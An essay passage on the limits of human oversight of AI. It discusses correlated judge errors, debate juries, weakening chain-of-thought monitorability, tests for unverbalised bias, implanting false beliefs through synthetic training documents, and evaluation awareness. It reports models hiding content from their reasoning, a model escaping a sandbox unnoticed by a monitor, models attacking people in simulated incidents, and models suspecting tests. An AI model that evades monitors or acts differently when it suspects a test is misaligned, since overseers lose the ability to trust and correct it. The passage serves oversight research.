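Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether to show that scientists' judgement can be wrong across a whole field. The example also applies to overseers who share assumptions. Several nineteenth-century papers on how the earth moves through the aether could all have contained correct reasoning from the assumption that the aether exists. Their agreement would have been very little evidence that it did, and they would all have lost their support if that assumption failed.

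An overseer can't always find the dependence by comparing papers two at a time. Suppose three papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and any two are both wrong 1% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together 1% of the time, ten times as often as if they were fully independent. Because every pairwise correlation is zero, the formula for effective judges would still give three full votes.

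Errors in different papers can also suddenly become correlated, even if they looked independent before. A future model might learn to influence its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Any papers that had assumed this couldn't happen would then be wrong at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to make the problem worse, because agents with the same weights and training data will produce far more papers, and those papers will have more in common. An agent could select a few key papers for people to study closely, but people would then rely on its judgement about which ones matter. Debate in its current form doesn't solve the problem either, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deduction, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. One technique from other safety-critical fields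 is to draw a network showing which evidence depends on which assumptions, but it helps only with assumptions that somebody has thought to include.

### When a jury helps

Some researchers still see a role for groups of human judges. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about debate, Voudouris (2026) proposes "debate-by-jury" as a possible remedy. Several people judge the same debate, because debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots.

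An argument that exploits one juror's blind spot may not work on the others. Suppose each of seven jurors is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate (ε in Irving's protocol) from 20% to about 3.3%. If all seven share the same blind spots, ε stays at 20%.

Voudouris calls the remedy partial and says that it requires jurors' errors to be relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, a vote can amplify it, as asking one mistaken judge repeatedly does, and adding jurors makes this worse. If each juror has a 40% chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority of a 101-person jury will be right only about 2% of the time. This can happen even if the jurors decide independently, so the overseer also needs a reason to think that most people like them would be right about this kind of question.

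A capable debater makes both requirements harder to meet, because it may be able to steer every debate to the 3.3% of questions that most jurors get wrong. Carro and colleagues found that mixed panels of models gained from deliberation, but they assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether a debater free to choose its claims would find one that fooled the whole panel. They report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial in a longer paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*.

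Majority voting is also a poor way for a jury of overseers to find hidden assumptions. Suppose each of seven overseers has an independent 10% chance of noticing that nobody has tested the grader. The chance that at least one notices is 52%, but the chance that a majority does is about 0.3%. If only one notices and can do nothing but vote, the other six will outvote them. It would be better to collect every overseer's objections before any vote and investigate each one, in line with Longino's condition that a community take up criticism. This takes time, since some objections will be mistaken. And if all seven overseers notice the same things, the chance that anyone mentions the grader is still 10%.

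## Can a model's commitments be found without relying on what it writes?

Adding overseers doesn't help much if the text they all read leaves out what the answer depends on. Researchers can instead change the model's input and see whether its decision changes, or measure its internal activity. Neither method requires the model to describe its reasoning accurately.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

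A language model does a great deal of computation for each word it writes, but a reader sees only the word. On a hard enough problem, the model has to write down intermediate results to make progress, so its chain of thought must contain at least part of the reasoning it uses. It can solve an easier problem without writing anything down, so any reasoning it does write may be an explanation of an answer it already had.

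More problems now count as easy in this sense. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

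Models can benefit from text that has nothing to do with the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately, but inserted a sequence, such as a list of animals, before the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, but it still raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. With this kind of filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also make its answers meet a hidden arithmetic condition without getting worse at its main task.

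The tasks were simple, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, and the paper doesn't claim that a model could evade a monitor this way in practice. Extra computation may not explain all of the gain, because in one multiplication test the gain remained even when the filler couldn't draw on the question.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing as their base versions get better at predicting text. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models improve. The institute's tests fit this. When told to leave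 certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

The institute also found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but it leaves few cases for comparison in which the model didn't consider this. If the same share applied to the safety assessment's 10,000 clean episodes, the model would have considered the possibility in all but about 400. By the rule of three, 400 clean episodes give an upper bound of about 0.75% on the rate of harm, 25 times the assessment's bound. Even in those 400, the model may have suspected an evaluation without the researchers detecting it.

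Asking the model what it assumes doesn't always solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications of a security incident, Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

An overseer could ignore the text and watch only what the model does, but this has become less reliable too. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes episodes in which it refused, which were 64% of the total, and the model was running without its usual safeguards. Watching also shows only what a model did in one situation, so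 an overseer has to change the situation to find out what the decision depended on.

### Changing one detail of a loan application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of applications that differed in a single respect, which in one pair was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A person checking either explanation step by step would find no mention of religion and perhaps nothing to object to.

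They call such a factor an unverbalised bias. Let c be the factor, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be two versions of an application x, one with more of c and one with less. M(x) is 1 if the model approves and 0 if it rejects. The decisions that flip fall into two groups:

D⁺ = applications with M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0

D⁻ = applications with M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1

The factor c is an unverbalised bias if D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain and the model cites c as a reason in at most a fraction τ of the flipped cases. Arcuschin and colleagues set τ at 30%. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

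Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The size of the effect and its reported p-value imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Claude didn't cite religion in around 300 of these, but the 130 flips against the minority religion suggest that many of the decisions were close calls. The experiment is good evidence that religion influenced Claude's decisions as a whole, but much weaker evidence about why it approved any particular applicant.

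The method has five steps, which the researchers automated:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might matter, without seeing any of the decisions.
2. Drop the factors that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
3. Write two versions of many applications for each remaining factor. Another model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways too. This removed 42% of the candidates.
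4. Collect the tested model's decisions on both versions, and check whether it cites the factor when its decision flips.
5. Repeat with more applications until the effect is clear or has little chance of becoming clear.

Testing many factors will produce false alarms unless the standard of evidence gets stricter as the number of factors grows. If 50 factors had no effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, two or three would probably look significant. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of factors, so each of 50 factors would have to pass at 0.1%. This makes their findings more credible, but it also makes the method miss some small effects.

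The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models now outperform all of them. The models decided which candidates to interview for a job, which loans to approve and which students to admit to university. Every effect of gender that the models didn't mention favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority groups. The method also found effects that earlier researchers hadn't thought to look for. QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who knew Spanish, though the job description didn't mention languages, and both Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

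The researchers tested the method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular factors. In 40 cases they told the model not to mention the bias in its reasoning, and the method found 34 of these biases. In another 40 they told it to state the bias openly, and the method correctly flagged none of them.

However, if a model writes that an applicant's race is "irrelevant to financial underwriting", the definition counts this as citing race, so race can't qualify as an unverbalised factor even if it changes the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such statements. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and the method found no unverbalised bias in its university admissions decisions. The paper acknowledges that the model could still have the underlying biases. An overseer who wants to know what drives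 a model's decisions should therefore look at every factor that changes them, including those its answers dismiss as irrelevant.

A more serious limit is that the method tests only the factors that another model proposes or that people add to its list. The model that proposes factors may have the same blind spots as the model under test, so it may miss the same factors.

Arcuschin and colleagues look for details that change a model's decision without the model citing them. Background commitments also call for the opposite test, because a model that takes graders for granted would fail to react to a detail that should change its decision. An overseer could give an AI reviewer two versions of many safety assessments, one reporting that the grader caught 19 of 20 known examples of harm and the other that it caught 4 of 20. If the reviewer approves the second version as often as the first, it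 isn't taking the grader's reliability into account. The test for unverbalised bias would miss this because the detail doesn't affect the decision. The overseer would also have to think of the grader before writing the two versions.

### Pressing a model until it gives way

Another approach is to challenge a model on propositions it should hardly ever give up. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried this with five: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth is round, that evolution is true, that people have landed on the moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They drew on the literature about hinges, but used "core belief" more broadly. They count elementary arithmetic as foundational in the strict sense, and the proposition about Madrid as an ordinary fact with many connections to others.

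Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model for up to 20 turns. Some challenges appealed to friendship or trust. Others questioned whether a language model can know anything at all, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. None offered evidence about the subjects of the false statements, which were arithmetic, the earth and Spain. The researchers counted it as a retreat if the model endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only became less confident.

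They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. Every model retreated under some line of conversation. The earlier models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the later ones resisted the appeals to friendship and rejected the premises behind them, but retreated when given sceptical arguments about their own knowledge.

These results don't show how often a model retreats. The researchers ran each conversation five times and marked a retreat at a given turn if it happened in any of the five runs. A model with a 20% chance of retreating at that turn would be marked about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and the mark wouldn't distinguish it from a model that retreated every time. Five runs of 20 turns also give a model 100 opportunities to retreat. With an independent 2% chance at each, it would have about an 87% chance of retreating at least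 once, though this is only a rough guide because turns in one conversation aren't independent. In the first experiments, the researchers also kept revising their prompts until the models gave way.

Sokol and colleagues set out to test the claim that a model protects a proposition in every conversation, and a single conversation in which the model abandons the proposition is enough to refute it. One such case doesn't show how often ordinary users would see this happen, or that "2 + 2 = 4" is no better protected than some minor fact. Showing the latter would require pressing the models equally hard on minor facts.

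The models defended the proposition until they could no longer answer the arguments against it, and then gave it up. None of them kept the proposition while admitting that it couldn't answer an argument. On Pritchard's account, people do that with a hinge. But Sokol and colleagues didn't put the same conversations to people, some of whom might also say that 2 + 2 = 5 to end an argument.

They also admit that a model may have been playing along. They excluded answers that it explicitly presented as hypothetical, but couldn't rule out that it was playing along without saying so. If a hinge is a way of acting, as Moyal-Sharrock holds, a better test would be to have the model add up a restaurant bill after it backs down. A correct total would suggest that the pressure had changed what the model wrote about arithmetic but not how it did arithmetic.

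### Learned or built in

Two models can behave identically and still differ in how firmly they hold a commitment. Suppose a neural network looks at two photographs of faces and estimates whether the people are siblings. It represents each photograph as a list of n numbers, v₁ and v₂, and calculates a score:

score(v₁, v₂) = v₁ᵀAv₂ + b

Here A is an n × n table of numbers and b is a single number. A higher score means the two people are more likely to be siblings.

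If Jack is Jill's sibling, then Jill is Jack's, so the order of the photographs shouldn't matter. One way to achieve this is to let the network learn every entry in A. With enough examples, the entry in row 1, column 2 should end up close to the entry in row 2, column 1, and likewise for the other pairs. Another way is to learn a table U and always set A = U + Uᵀ, which adds to each entry of U its mirror image across the diagonal. Both orders then get the same score whatever U contains.

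The first network's commitment to symmetry is in its learned parameters, while the second's is in its architecture. Swapping the photographs may not reveal this difference in the finished networks. Retraining both to recognise older siblings would, because order matters for that relation. The first network can learn it, since its mirror-image entries can take different values, but the second can't, since its design forces them to be equal.

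A test of behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether a commitment would survive more training. It also covers only the inputs tested, so the first network might still give different scores for a few unusual pairs of faces. One line of algebra shows that the second network can't do this for any pair.

The built-in symmetry resembles a hinge, since no photograph can change it in the second network. But people can still test it, for example by comparing the two designs on families they know. Overseers may therefore be able to test a commitment that is fixed in the model.

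Most of a language model's background commitments about graders or physics are probably in its learned parameters, since engineers don't usually design an architecture around such facts. If so, training can also put false commitments there.

### Planting a false belief on purpose

Overseers who look for a model's hidden commitments usually can't tell how many they missed, because they have no list of the real ones to check against. Researchers can create a known commitment by training a model to believe something false, and then check whether anything reveals it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* to find out how deeply a model comes to believe an implanted fact.

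The experiments used 24 false facts, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a claim that a certain golfer turned down a move to a rival tour, and others were absurd, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law. The most effective way to implant a fact was to have a language model write tens of thousands of documents set in a world where the fact is true, including news stories, textbooks and academic papers, and then train the target model on 40,000 of them mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The experiments also tested stating the fact persuasively in the prompt and editing the model's parameters directly.

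Models trained on the documents used the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them. One model learned that cakes normally bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. The researchers tested these models on related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. A maintenance estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The model has no reason to argue for the temperature in that estimate, so it works as a background commitment.

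Questioning mostly failed to expose the trained-in beliefs. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the error in a text based on the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns. Models often gave up beliefs that came only from the prompt, but they usually kept trained-in beliefs unless those beliefs were absurd. Some models argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, also kept the beliefs when it thought for longer before answering.

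The debater in these conversations had been told which fact was false. An overseer who had to guess which of a model's thousands of beliefs to challenge would presumably do worse.

A model trained on the false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An overseer who relied on that criticism would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't rely on the law. By giving a model problems to solve and checking its answers against independent figures, overseers can find commitments that direct questions don't reveal.

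Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with linear probes. When a model reads a statement, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a list of weights w and a number b, chosen so that w·h + b is positive for statements known to be true and negative for statements known to be false. The researchers then applied the probes to implanted facts. Facts given only in the prompt still looked different from genuine knowledge in the model's internal state, as did trained-in facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. But many of the more plausible trained-in facts looked much like genuine knowledge.

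This is expected, because the probe measures whether the model treats a statement as true, not whether the statement is true. A probe might help catch a model that writes something it represents as false. It offers little help with a model that has learned to treat "automated graders are reliable" as true, because the probe would classify the statement as true and an overseer with the same belief would see nothing wrong.

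Later work supports the contrast between prompts and training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents paired with the facts those documents assumed, so that it would learn to treat facts listed in its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the beliefs under several turns of push-back. When Carro and colleagues tested debate on model judges, they set the judges' false beliefs through instructions. A judge that had acquired the same belief in training might be harder to correct.

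Developers now also use internal measurements on released models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the signs were connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5 in 32%.

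Such measurements can pick up a suspicion the model never writes down, so they are valuable for the safety assessment's second condition. But cheema argues that Anthropic's wording leaves even the 43% hard to interpret, and that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model that is a little more cautious when it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that stops cheating only when it suspects a test. To tell the two apart, researchers would need an experiment like the one on loan applications, in which they strengthen or weaken the signs of a test and compare what the model does. The auditors also had to decide in advance to look for evaluation awareness.

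### Writing the background down

All these methods try to recover commitments from a model that already has them. In 2020, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggested instead training AI systems so that their background commitments would be explicit from the start. His post *Learning the prior* proposes searching for a text, z, that states what a person would need to know to answer a certain kind of question well. The text could contain facts, rules of thumb and descriptions of how things work.

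Given questions xᵢ with known answers yᵢ, the aim is to find the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the text z before seeing the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely they would consider the answer yᵢ if they took z for granted. The person, or a model that imitates them, then uses the best z to answer new questions. Ordinary training also fits the data, but it does so with network parameters that nobody can read, and these may generalise to new questions in ways no person would endorse.

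Suppose an overseer is considering two background statements about a grader. According to z₁, it catches 90% of harmful transcripts in any language. According to z₂, it catches 90% in English but only 30% in Welsh. The overseer initially gives z₁ a probability of 0.95 and z₂ a probability of 0.05. The data consist of ten harmful transcripts in Welsh, of which the grader caught four. Using natural logarithms, the totals are

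z₁: log 0.95 + 4 log 0.9 + 6 log 0.1 ≈ −14.3

z₂: log 0.05 + 4 log 0.3 + 6 log 0.7 ≈ −10.0

z₂ has the higher total, so the system would adopt it despite the overseer's initial view. Other people could then read that the grader is weak in Welsh and check the claim with more transcripts.

If all the data had been in English, both statements would have fitted equally well, and the method would have chosen z₁ for its higher prior probability. The method can therefore correct an assumption only where the data bear on it. It also relies on judgements that don't appear in z, such as how plausible each statement is and what follows from it. As Carroll's Tortoise showed, even if those judgements were added to the text, someone would still have to apply it.

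For a realistic task, z, the explicit background, would be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggested representing it with a model that answers questions about its contents, and using methods such as debate to keep the answers honest. The explicit background would then depend on the same kind of oversight it was meant to improve.

Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, explained the idea again in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. It has remained mainly a theoretical proposal. Later that year, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked more directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* how to train a model to report what it already knows. They raised a difficulty for plans that depend on people learning what the AI has learned, since ordinary training may discover useful patterns faster than people can understand them. A system limited to a background people could follow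 would then make worse predictions than one without that limit, and developers would have a reason to prefer the one nobody could inspect.
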